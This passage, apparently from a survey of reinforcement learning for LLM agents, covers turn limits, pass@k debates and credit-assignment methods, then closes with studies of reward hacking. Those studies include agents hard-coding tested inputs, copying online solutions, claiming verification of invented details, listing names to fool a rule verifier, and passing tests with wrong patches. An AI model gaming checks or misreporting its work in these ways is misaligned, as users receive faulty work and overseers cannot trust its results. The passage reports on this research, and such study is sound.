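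For whole trajectories they added up, turn by turn, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

LLR = Σₜ [log π_trained(rₜ | hₜ) − log π_base(rₜ | hₜ)],

where rₜ is the full response at turn t, including its reasoning, and hₜ is the history before it. This total reached about 228 for the trained model's successful trajectories and 26 for the base model's. A gap remained when the researchers compared trajectories of similar length. They suggest that training makes the model better at assembling plausible actions into long, successful sequences.

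The size of the ratio can be misleading. A model usually gives its own outputs more probability than another model does, so a positive value is expected. The total also includes the wording of the reasoning, and the base model may solve the task another way even if it is very unlikely to write one exact trajectory.

### Training with different turn limits

Recovering from mistakes takes extra turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. The coding problems are still solvable under a shorter limit, since the agent could in principle submit a correct program on its first turn.

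Their remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the same reward but picks a random turn limit for each group of rollouts, between 10% and 100% of the maximum, and states it in the prompt. An agent that runs out of turns gets a reward of 0. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter models solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Task and training | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
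| DeepCoder-MT, base model | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| DeepCoder-MT, GRPO | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, GRPO with BudgetMix | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| FrozenLake, base model | 30.3 | 49.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| FrozenLake, GRPO | 28.7 | 55.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| FrozenLake, GRPO with BudgetMix | 37.6 | 61.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

With ordinary GRPO and a quarter of the turns, the larger model's success rate on DeepCoder-MT fell from 42.8% to 31.5%. BudgetMix raised it to 45.5% and stopped the decline in step quality. A short turn limit rules out trajectories that succeed only through repeated repair, so the reward becomes sparser but depends more on getting early steps right.

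Part of the benefit may come from training on prompts that state shorter turn limits, since a model trained only with the full limit never receives such prompts. Exact scores for every move also helped on FrozenLake, but such scores are rarely available for realistic tasks.

The finding about single decisions comes from tests of small models on two tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe their inserted errors as proxies, and an agent's natural mistakes may be harder to notice or repair. The dependence on turn limits has broader support because it also appeared on the terminal, database and tool-calling tasks.

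### New abilities or better odds

Zhu and colleagues found that the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models even when both had up to 128 attempts at each task. The best-known result for single answers is the opposite. Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n sampled responses are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

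where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 3 correct responses out of 256, for example, pass@64 is 58%.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that they had held out of training, in percent.

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
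| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Given many attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, a trained model solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Such a loss is easy to miss when accuracy is measured on single attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%, but single-attempt accuracy on the problem drops by only about one percentage point.

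*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k counts lucky answers as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model was ahead for every k. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found at least one sound solution for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Lucky answers therefore probably explain only part of the result.

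Other researchers report that reinforcement learning does extend the base model's abilities. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which released several of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, concludes that training is "not merely reranking". *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 project in which a model trained for much longer solved some problems that the base model had failed in extensive sampling. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine the separate skills it already had for a task.

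The newest evidence on single answers mostly favours Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count from two mathematics benchmarks in which 0–1% of problems could be solved by the trained model but not by its base model. It also notes that nobody has supplied the knowledge a base model lacks and then tested whether reinforcement learning can acquire it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a trained 14-billion-parameter model beat its base model with up to 16 attempts per problem but fell behind it with 64, though the test had only 30 problems.

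### Why agents may differ

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared tasks with and without search in one experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent on 200 questions, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question. On questions that required two searches, the second based on the result of the first, it solved 81%, compared with 77% for the base model. On mathematics problems without search, both solved 84%.

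The experiment is too small to settle the matter. The agent gained five two-search questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. The unchanged mathematics score is also weak evidence, since the training included no mathematics. There is clearer evidence that the agent outperformed imitation. A model trained to copy expert searches on the same 200 questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine questions that this model missed, and missed one that it solved.

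The length of the tasks offers a simple explanation for the difference. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model gets each right with probability 0.6 and never recovers from a mistake. It completes the task with probability 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, and has a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If training leaves the error rate unchanged but lets the agent repair half of its mistakes, each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises to 77%. The agent appears to have gained a new ability, although its first choice at each step is no better than before. It also needs extra turns for the repairs, which fits what Zhu and colleagues found.

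The same arithmetic helps reconcile the two likelihood analyses. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned quite high likelihood to a trained model's answers, but they examined only two problems and used perplexity, which averages over tokens. A total log ratio of 228 spread over 10,000 tokens changes perplexity by about 2%.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the task. Qwen models had trained on a great deal of mathematics before reinforcement learning, while a small model may have had little training in reading an error message and trying again.

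The dispute is partly about what "beyond the base model" means. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the base model would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. The phrase can therefore only mean beyond what the base model solves in a feasible number of attempts. By that standard, outcome training has extended what small agents can do on long tasks, but the evidence for a similar gain on tasks that need a single answer is much weaker.

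## Dividing one outcome among many steps, 2024 to 2026

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, and agents now produce long rollouts. In his survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang says an agent's rollout usually lasts 10 to more than 100 turns and often contains 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. A final score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information about all the decisions in a rollout.

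Suppose one early choice raises an agent's chance of success from 50% to 55%. Each outcome is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so measuring the difference with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 200 rollouts for each choice. DeepSeek-R1's training used 16 rollouts per question. Zhang also cites a 2025 project, RAGEN, in which agents trained on sparse final scores started repeating the same safe actions.

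Many researchers have tried to get more training signal from the same score. By the end of July 2026, Zhang had collected 56 methods mainly meant to divide credit for an outcome among the steps that led to it. Thirty-one are wholly or partly for agents, 21 are for reasoning in a single response, and four are for teams of agents.

### Value, action value and advantage

Most of these methods build on three quantities. The value of a state, V(s), is the reward the agent can expect if it continues from s with its current policy. When the reward is 1 or 0, this is the chance of success. The action value, Q(s, a), is the chance of success if the agent first takes action a and then continues with its policy. The advantage is the difference between them:

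A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

For a turn, s is everything in the agent's context before it responds, and a is the whole response. For a token, s also includes the part of the response already written, and a is the next token. Turn-level credit can distinguish a useful search from a useless one, while token-level credit can distinguish the wrong file name in a command from the harmless words around it.

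The advantage of a turn is, on average, the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. The table shows a coding agent's failed attempt to fix a bug. The last column gives the values for outcome-only training with a baseline of 0.5, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Turn | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage | Outcome-only credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the files | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
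| 2. Finds the failing test | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3. Rewrites the wrong file | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 4. Reads the new error message | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 5. Submits without a fix | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The advantages add up to −0.5, the final reward of 0 minus the initial 0.5 chance of success. They divide this shortfall among the turns that caused it, whereas outcome-only training penalizes finding the failing test as heavily as rewriting the wrong file.

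As in the maze, averaging over many rollouts would eventually correct this, but with exact advantages, far fewer rollouts would be enough. But nobody knows the probabilities in the table, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate them.

### Learned critics

PPO's second network is called a critic, and it predicts the value of each state. Generalized advantage estimation, a method from 2015, then combines the critic's predictions with the rewards that actually arrived:

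δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ),
Aₖ = δₖ + γλAₖ₊₁.

Here rₖ is the reward at step k, γ is the discount factor, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on later events. If γ = 1 and a critic predicts every chance in the table correctly, the estimate for turn 3 with λ = 0 is −0.4, the immediate change in value. With λ = 1, it is −0.6, the final reward minus the value before the turn. Lowering λ makes the estimate depend more on the critic's accuracy and less on chance events after the turn.

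Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, apply this calculation twice, once along the sequence of turns and once along the sequence of tokens. One critic network has two outputs, one for each kind of value. The credit for token j of turn k is

A(k, j) = A_turn(k) + α [A_token(k, j) − average of A_token over turn k].

The bracketed term averages zero over the response, so the turn advantage alone sets the average credit. For example, if a turn has an advantage of −0.4 and its three tokens have advantages of −0.1, −0.7 and −0.1, the token average is −0.3. With α = 1, the final credits are −0.2, −0.8 and −0.2. The middle token gets most of the blame, and the average is still −0.4.

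Subtracting the average made a large difference on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 72.8% of tasks with the formula above and on 55.0% when Chen and colleagues added the two advantages directly. With the same critic, token credit alone gave 67.4% and turn credit alone gave 59.8%. Turn credit alone reached 68.0% with a critic trained only on turn values, so part of the benefit depends on how the critic is trained.

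A full-sized critic takes a lot of compute. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the pretrained model's 28 layers, which reduced the time spent on the critic by about 87% in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and by 91% in WebShop. The smaller critic also led to higher success rates than the full one.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA succeeded on 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 76.0% of WebShop tasks. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a vision-language model trained on a sparse reward solved 84.9% of levels, compared with 28.7% for GRPO. The error margins for these three benchmarks come from sampling each trained model's answers three times, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

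All of this assumes that the critic can recognise a promising state. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this on mathematics problems. They sampled five next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether PPO's critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic did hardly better than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because it had memorised typical openings and later steps vary more.

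### Restarting from the middle

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with direct measurement. A language model can resume from any point in a text if it receives the text up to that point. VinePPO therefore samples K fresh continuations from each intermediate state and averages their rewards:

V̂(s) = (1 / K) Σ R(continuation).

The advantage of a reasoning step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. The continuations are used only to estimate these values, not to train the policy directly.

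The estimate is correct on average but noisy. With the default K of 9, a true chance of 0.6 produces estimates with a standard deviation of 0.16. The estimated advantage of turn 3 in the table would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, half the size of the effect. Halving that standard deviation would take 36 continuations from each state. Most reasoning steps matter far less than turn 3, so nine continuations give little information about any one of them, but the errors average out over many updates.

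VinePPO's sampling made each round of training up to five times slower than PPO for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one. It also reached higher test accuracy for the same training accuracy.

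This approach takes much more computation with agents. Nine continuations from every turn of a 64-turn trajectory would add 576 partial trajectories, equivalent to roughly 290 full ones, for each rollout. Each continuation also needs a copy of the environment as it was at that turn. According to Zhang, resetting a software sandbox takes seconds to minutes, and some environments, such as a live website or a conversation with a person, can't be reset at all.

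### Comparing actions in the same state

An agent that gets lost often returns to the same page or room, and other rollouts of the same task pass through it too. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats as free comparisons. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. The agent produces a group of rollouts for one task, as in GRPO.
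2. The algorithm finds every state that occurs more than once and collects the actions taken there.
3. It gives each action its discounted return, the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by γ for every step of delay.
4. The action's step-level advantage is its return minus the average return of the group, optionally divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. The algorithm combines this with the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole rollout.

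In an example from WebShop, the agent in one rollout clicks the second item on a results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In another rollout, the agent clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. If γ is 0.95 and the reward arrives with the correct click, the returns are 1 for the first item, 0.95² ≈ 0.90 for the second item, and 0 for "next page". Their average is 0.63, so the advantages are +0.37, +0.27 and −0.63.

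The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. Its advantage is lower than the right click's only because of the discount. More visits to the page would raise the average if most of them led to success, and could make the wrong click's advantage negative.

GiGPO needs no critic and no extra rollouts, and Feng and colleagues report that it adds less than 0.002% to the training time. Its success rate was higher than GRPO's by more than 12 points in ALFWorld and more than 9 points in WebShop.

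The method depends on states repeating exactly. If a state occurs only once, its group has one member, so the average equals that member's own return and the advantage is 0. Su and Wen (2026) point out in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* that this is normal for agents that type shell commands, because nearly every output can be unique. In their tests, GiGPO scored below GSPO in seven of nine comparisons. GSPO is a relative of GRPO that keeps one advantage per rollout.

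Su and Wen compare commands instead of states. They parse each command into its grammatical structure and group rollouts with similar command sequences, ignoring differences in file names. Their method beat GSPO in eight of the nine comparisons. On one set of questions about files, it answered 46.5% correctly, compared with 25.5% for GSPO.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, also compare states but match them less strictly. Their method, ProxMO, computes an action's baseline from all rollouts of the same task, giving more weight to those whose state at that step has similar wording. At their default setting, a state with a similarity of 0.9 counts 7.4 times as much as one with 0.7. Training took about 1% longer than with GRPO.

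This reduces the problem of unique states but does not remove it. The formula includes an action's own return in its baseline, with a similarity of 1. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight have a similarity of 0.5, the action's own return makes up about 95% of its baseline, and the advantage shrinks almost to zero. Texts with similar wording can also differ in important ways, as "file saved" and "file not saved" do.

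The table shows success rates, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter model that both teams used. Chen and colleagues took their figures for GRPO and GiGPO from Feng and colleagues' paper.

| Method | ALFWorld, in Chen and colleagues | WebShop, in Chen and colleagues | ALFWorld, in Fang and colleagues | WebShop, in Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 | 79.8 | 67.2 |
| GiGPO | 90.2 | 75.2 | 89.5 | 74.8 |
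| VETTA | 95.5 | 76.0 | – | – |
| ProxMO | – | – | 94.5 | 76.5 |

Most of the gain comes from assigning credit in some way to parts of a rollout rather than only to the whole. On WebShop, the three finer-grained methods score within two points of each other, which is less than the 3.8-point spread reported for GiGPO's own score.

### Learned progress and process rewards

Another approach is to train a model to estimate how far along the agent is. Zhang describes SPA-RL (2025), in which a small network gives each intermediate state a progress score p between 0 and 1. The credit for a turn is the increase in progress:

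cₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁.

Training pushes the last score towards the final reward, so the credits add up to roughly the reward minus the initial score. The network is tiny compared with a language model and adds almost no compute. Zhang classes the evidence for SPA-RL as limited but suggestive, and leaves the method out of the 56 core methods because it is closer to reward design.

Using a progress score means assuming that what usually accompanies success also contributes to it. If successful agents tend to write a neat summary before they submit, the network may learn to score the summary as progress, even though the work was already finished.

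A process reward model scores each step. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 system for mathematics, labels the training steps automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and marking the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. This resembles VinePPO's measurement, but the trained model can score new steps without further sampling. For agents, sampling means running the environment again, so AgentPRM (2025) learns turn values from the differences between successive predictions, as a critic does. According to Zhang, AgentPRM reports eight times better sample efficiency than labelling by continuations.

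If a method adds up the step scores, a long solution with a mistake can outscore a short correct one. For example, five steps scored 0.9 and one faulty step scored 0.1 total 4.6, while a correct solution with three steps scored 0.9 totals 2.7. PURE (2025) instead values a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps, which gives the flawed solution 0.1 and the correct one 0.9.

Steps in mathematics can often be checked, but an agent's steps usually can't, since whether a search query was a good idea, for example, depends on what it returns. Labels based on continuations have the same weakness as the final check, because a step with faulty reasoning counts as correct if it tends to lead to the right answer. Labels from people who judge the reasoning itself would add new information, but they would also change the reward and require paying for annotation again.

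### The likelihood of the right answer

When a question has a known answer, measuring progress can take less computation. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. After each action, the researchers gave the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the original model and measured the probability it assigned to the right answer. The agent never saw the answer during the search.

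Let ℓₖ be the average log probability of the answer's tokens after k actions. It is 0 if the answer is certain and negative otherwise. TRACE defines the remaining gap as dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε, where ε = 0.1 prevents division by zero, and the credit for the next action as

δₖ = log (dₖ / dₖ₊₁).

An action that halves the gap earns log 2 ≈ 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. For example, a search might leave the gap unchanged at 3.2, after which opening a page halves it to 1.6 and finding a passage halves it again to 0.8. These three actions earn 0, 0.69 and 0.69. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so pointless searches can't raise it, much as in potential-based shaping.

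The search should get some credit for the page it led to, so TRACE averages each action's credit with that of the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The search in the example then gets (0.8 × 0.69 + 0.64 × 0.69) / 2.44 ≈ 0.41. With this averaging, the exact cancellation no longer holds. TRACE also gives the last few actions a share of the final outcome. It then multiplies the resulting turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

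The table shows percent accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions over a fixed set of documents, and average accuracy across BrowseComp-Plus and three open-web tests.

| Training | 4B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B model, average | 30B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
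| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO here, unlike on household tasks and shopping. The additional credit from TRACE also has to be applied sparingly. With the longest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tried, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 28.9%, below GRPO's. They caution that they trained each of these variants only once, so small differences mean little.

TRACE adds little computation beyond scoring the answer at each stage with the frozen model, but it requires an answer that is short and known in advance. Tao and colleagues doubt that the method would transfer directly to software repairs that span several files, or to open-ended requests. TRACE also assumes that a more predictable answer means more evidence. If the answer is "Lisbon", a page that lists European capitals may make the word more probable without giving the agent any evidence about the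 question.

### When the data can reveal credit

Most of these estimates are predictions, and a good prediction of success need not measure what an action contributed. Zhang sets out when a measurement is possible. He defines the credit for an action a as a contrast with some reference action a′, taken from the same state z:

Δ = E[R | a, z] − E[R | a′, z].

The state z includes anything hidden that affects what happens next. The definition also fixes how the agent continues and which verifier scores the result.

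The credit an action gets depends on what it is compared with. The agent in the first table had a 20% chance of success after rewriting the wrong file. Suppose it would have had a 90% chance after rewriting the right file and a 50% chance after rerunning the tests. The credit for its mistake is −0.7 compared with rewriting the right file, −0.3 compared with rerunning the tests, and −0.4 compared with its policy's average chance of success.

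If an experimenter can restore the exact state, try both actions and let the agent continue under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of Δ. Zhang proves this and warns that restoring the text may not be enough. A tool may have changed a file that doesn't appear in the transcript. Even when the task involves only text, feeding a passage back to a model may not recreate its internal state exactly, which adds noise to estimates like VinePPO's.

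Without restoration, a log of text, actions and rewards may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip, which a small story can make concrete. An agent looks after a server with a status light that is red half the time and green half the time. The agent sees the light, but the log does not record it. The agent restarts the server when the light is red and waits when it is green, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this log:

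| Light | Logged action and result | World A: the other action | World B: the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Restart, success | Waiting fails | Waiting succeeds |
| Green | Wait, success | Restarting succeeds | Restarting fails |

In world A, restarting always works and waiting works half the time, while in world B these success rates are swapped. Restarting therefore contributes +0.5 on average in world A and −0.5 in world B. Both worlds produce identical logs, so more entries would not help tell them apart.

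The example relies on a log that omits something the agent saw, but a training system can store the agent's entire input. The agent then samples its action from a known distribution, so its choice can't depend on anything hidden. Comparing outcomes across many rollouts with the same input therefore reveals which action is better, which is why REINFORCE works. After a few turns, however, hardly any two rollouts have the same input. Methods that merge different histories, as GiGPO can when it matches only the current page, get more comparisons but reintroduce hidden differences.

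### What the comparisons control for

Zhang also audited how 42 of the 56 core methods were tested. Forty of the 42 papers compared their method with one that scores whole trajectories, and 39 tested their method without the new form of credit. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget in their comparisons, and 21 matched them in part. Without a matched budget, a method that samples extra continuations may score higher only because it uses more computation.

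Only ten of the 42 papers repeated training to measure how much results varied. Seven repeated only the evaluation, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The papers are not a random sample, and a missing error bar doesn't mean a method fails. But reinforcement learning results can vary a great deal between runs, as Suhr and Artzi found in SCENE, so a gain of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence.

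The audit leaves open whether a developer with a fixed budget does better with more rollouts and crude credit assignment or fewer rollouts and finer credit assignment. Zhang found no systematic comparison of the two, and conjectures that finer credit assignment helps more as trajectories get longer.

### Exact credit for the wrong reward

Every estimate in this section takes the reward as given. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe VinePPO as a way to optimise a given reward, not to design a new one. Zhang's definition of credit includes the verifier, so changing the verifier changes the credit.

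Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers. The verifier runs eight tests from a file the agent can read. On turn 3, the agent writes a function that looks up the eight tested numerals and returns the expected results. Its chance of earning the reward rises from 0.3 to 1. If it had written a real conversion with a minor bug to fix later, the chance might have risen to 0.5.

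The exact advantage of the hard-coded version is +0.7, and that of the honest attempt is +0.2. Restoring the state before turn 3 and trying both actions thousands of times would confirm these figures. Outcome-only training would give +0.7 to every turn of the successful rollout, including the turns in which the agent only read the request. Perfect credit assignment would give those turns nothing and reinforce only the turn in which the agent cheated, so the agent would learn to cheat from fewer examples.

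If the verifier also ran the function on numerals outside the test file, the same turn might lower the chance of success from 0.2 to 0, giving it an advantage of −0.2. The agent's action and the estimation method are the same in both cases, so the verifier alone determines whether training encourages or discourages the hard-coding.

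## Agents that pass the check and miss the request, 2025 and 2026

The Roman numeral function that looks up eight test cases is an invented example, but researchers have found very similar patches in data used to train coding agents. Most spurious programs from the earlier parsers produced the right answer by coincidence. An agent built on a capable language model can instead exploit the gap between the reward and the instruction by opening a test file, working out what the tests check, and writing code for those cases only.

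### What a passing score can hide

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 trajectories that had passed tasks from five agent benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the work doesn't show the ability that the task was meant to test. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the trajectory contains evidence of three things:

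- a concrete way around the evaluation, or a deliberate misrepresentation of the work,
- a knowing choice to use it, unless the act is deceptive in itself,
- an effect on the score, or an attempt to have one.

In one task, an agent had to write seven tests for a software project. It wrote all seven and they ran successfully, but it put them in a new file instead of the existing one the grading rubric required. The verifier gave full credit anyway. Luo and colleagues label this pass unearned but not a violation, because nothing suggests that the agent chose the wrong file to gain credit. They treat it as a mismatch between the task and its verifier.

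Another agent retrieved only the opening words of an article that listed works of art. It then gave details that were not in the retrieved text and said it had verified everything. It probably made the details up, but the trajectory doesn't show that it was aiming at a weakness in the grading, so this pass is not a violation either. In a third task, an agent did commit a violation. It had to write a test file, and it found the project's own version online, requested the text "verbatim" and reproduced its expected values.

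Most of the semantic-parsing research is about accidental success, which is another distinct problem. When a parser read the Gold column to answer a question about silver medals, its answer was correct and only its method was wrong.

| Case | Is the result right? | Was the agent aiming at the check? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental success | Yes, in this context | No | The same method in a new context |
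| Inadequate work, weak check | No, or only partly | No | A stricter check of the same work |
| Exploitation of the check | Sometimes | Yes | The trajectory |

Some of what benchmarks count as cheating invalidates a measurement without harming the user. An agent that copies the official solution can produce a correct result, and no test of the finished code would reveal the copying. A user who only wanted the bug fixed might be satisfied. The code that memorised Roman numerals, by contrast, would fail on any numeral outside the test file.

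Sorting passes this way requires judgement. When two of the researchers independently labelled 39 trajectories as legitimate, unearned or a violation, they agreed on 31. In every disagreement, the same researcher gave the harsher label. Luo and colleagues used language models to label the full set, and the models' labels matched the human labels on all 31 trajectories where the two researchers agreed.

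### Rules that only list the examples

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a reasoning task in which exploitation is easy to recognise. The model reads facts about trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The model is told to find the underlying pattern, but the standard verifier checks only that the rule covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

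To detect this, Helff and colleagues use a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. They rename every train and car, leave properties such as colour unchanged, and rerun the model's original output. The renaming breaks an output that lists names but not one that states a general rule.

Suppose there are two trains. The eastbound one has a short red car, the westbound one has a long blue car, and the task's author intended colour to distinguish them.

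| Output | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | 1 | 1 |
| A train is eastbound if it has a short car | 1 | 1 |
| Train 0 is eastbound | 1 | 0 |

The renamed trains serve the same purpose as the altered tables that Pasupat and Liang used to expose spurious programs. They take much less work to make, because renaming doesn't change any of the right answers and nobody has to supply new ones. For the same reason, renaming can expose a model that has abandoned the task, but not one that has found the wrong pattern, such as the rule about short cars, which fits by coincidence.

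The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, repeatedly produced lists instead of rules. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as models without such training, never did. Of these shortcuts, 458 occurred in the harder half of the task's 20 difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest.

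In some outputs, the model phrased the list as a rule about particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model used this form because it was instructed to give a rule.

GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their rewards, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model with Olmo 3's training procedure and changed only the verifier. With the standard verifier, the rewards on the original and new names began to diverge midway through training, and the gap kept widening. With a verifier that used new names, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that a model trained with a weak verifier can learn to exploit it, though it comes from one pair of models and one kind of puzzle.

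The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on tasks that require several tool calls. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, exploited the tasks substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9%. Anthropic also trains its models with reinforcement learning, so that kind of training does not by itself determine how often a model exploits tasks.

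### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Most verifiable rewards for coding agents come from test suites. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026, revised November 2026) examines how often such tests accept a wrong solution. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each task has a set of tests and an official fix.

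Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that would pass the tests without solving the reported problem. He gave the model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and told it not to reproduce the fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the official fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the official fix.

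| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the patch differed on an input described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The stronger attacker more than doubled the rate on the same tests, so a check that works for one generation of models may fail with the next. The second column is the safer guide to whether a patch missed the request. Elsewhere, the report may not cover the input on which the two versions differ, and the difference may not matter.

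Comparing patches with the official fix also removed many false alarms. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't receive the beginning of the official fix, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be that fix. Repairing a small bug is often the shortest way to pass the tests.

These figures come from a model instructed to cheat, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat when asked to fix a bug. To study that, Rajan examined some of the 5,016 trajectories used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The developers had kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests.

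Of 873 patches that Rajan ran, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the official fix on an input described in the task. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 60 of these as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless, for example because they only returned results in a different order, and 18 as unclear. The estimated share of wrong fixes ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how Rajan combined these labels with a second model's review. No person checked the labels. The same procedure gave 5.4% for a second public training set and 2.3% for a sample from a third.

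Some of the wrong fixes are inadequate work, and others exploit the tests. One patch passed the tests despite loading only 400 of the 589 required components. Another detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table made for those seeds. An agent trained on these trajectories would learn from both kinds of wrong fix.

Agents seem to exploit such gaps less often than the gaps occur. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, a single round of attacks found a hackable flaw in 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but model reviewers judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from its public leaderboard to be wrong. Repeated attacks on 61 scientific tasks all failed.

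It is also unclear how much a few bad rewards harm an agent's ability. Rajan makes no claim about this but cites a preregistered experiment in which training on leaky tests changed performance on new programming problems by only 0.20 points.

### Cheating when the answers are within reach

Auditors who search ordinary trajectories for cheating can miss it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an early search by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On research-engineering tasks, METR first looked for runs of OpenAI's o3 model with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the task families where it had found cheating, and found far more, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced suspicious scores. Where scores couldn't exceed 1, cheated runs didn't stand out, so METR had another model search for them. The score search and the model search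 both raised many false alarms.

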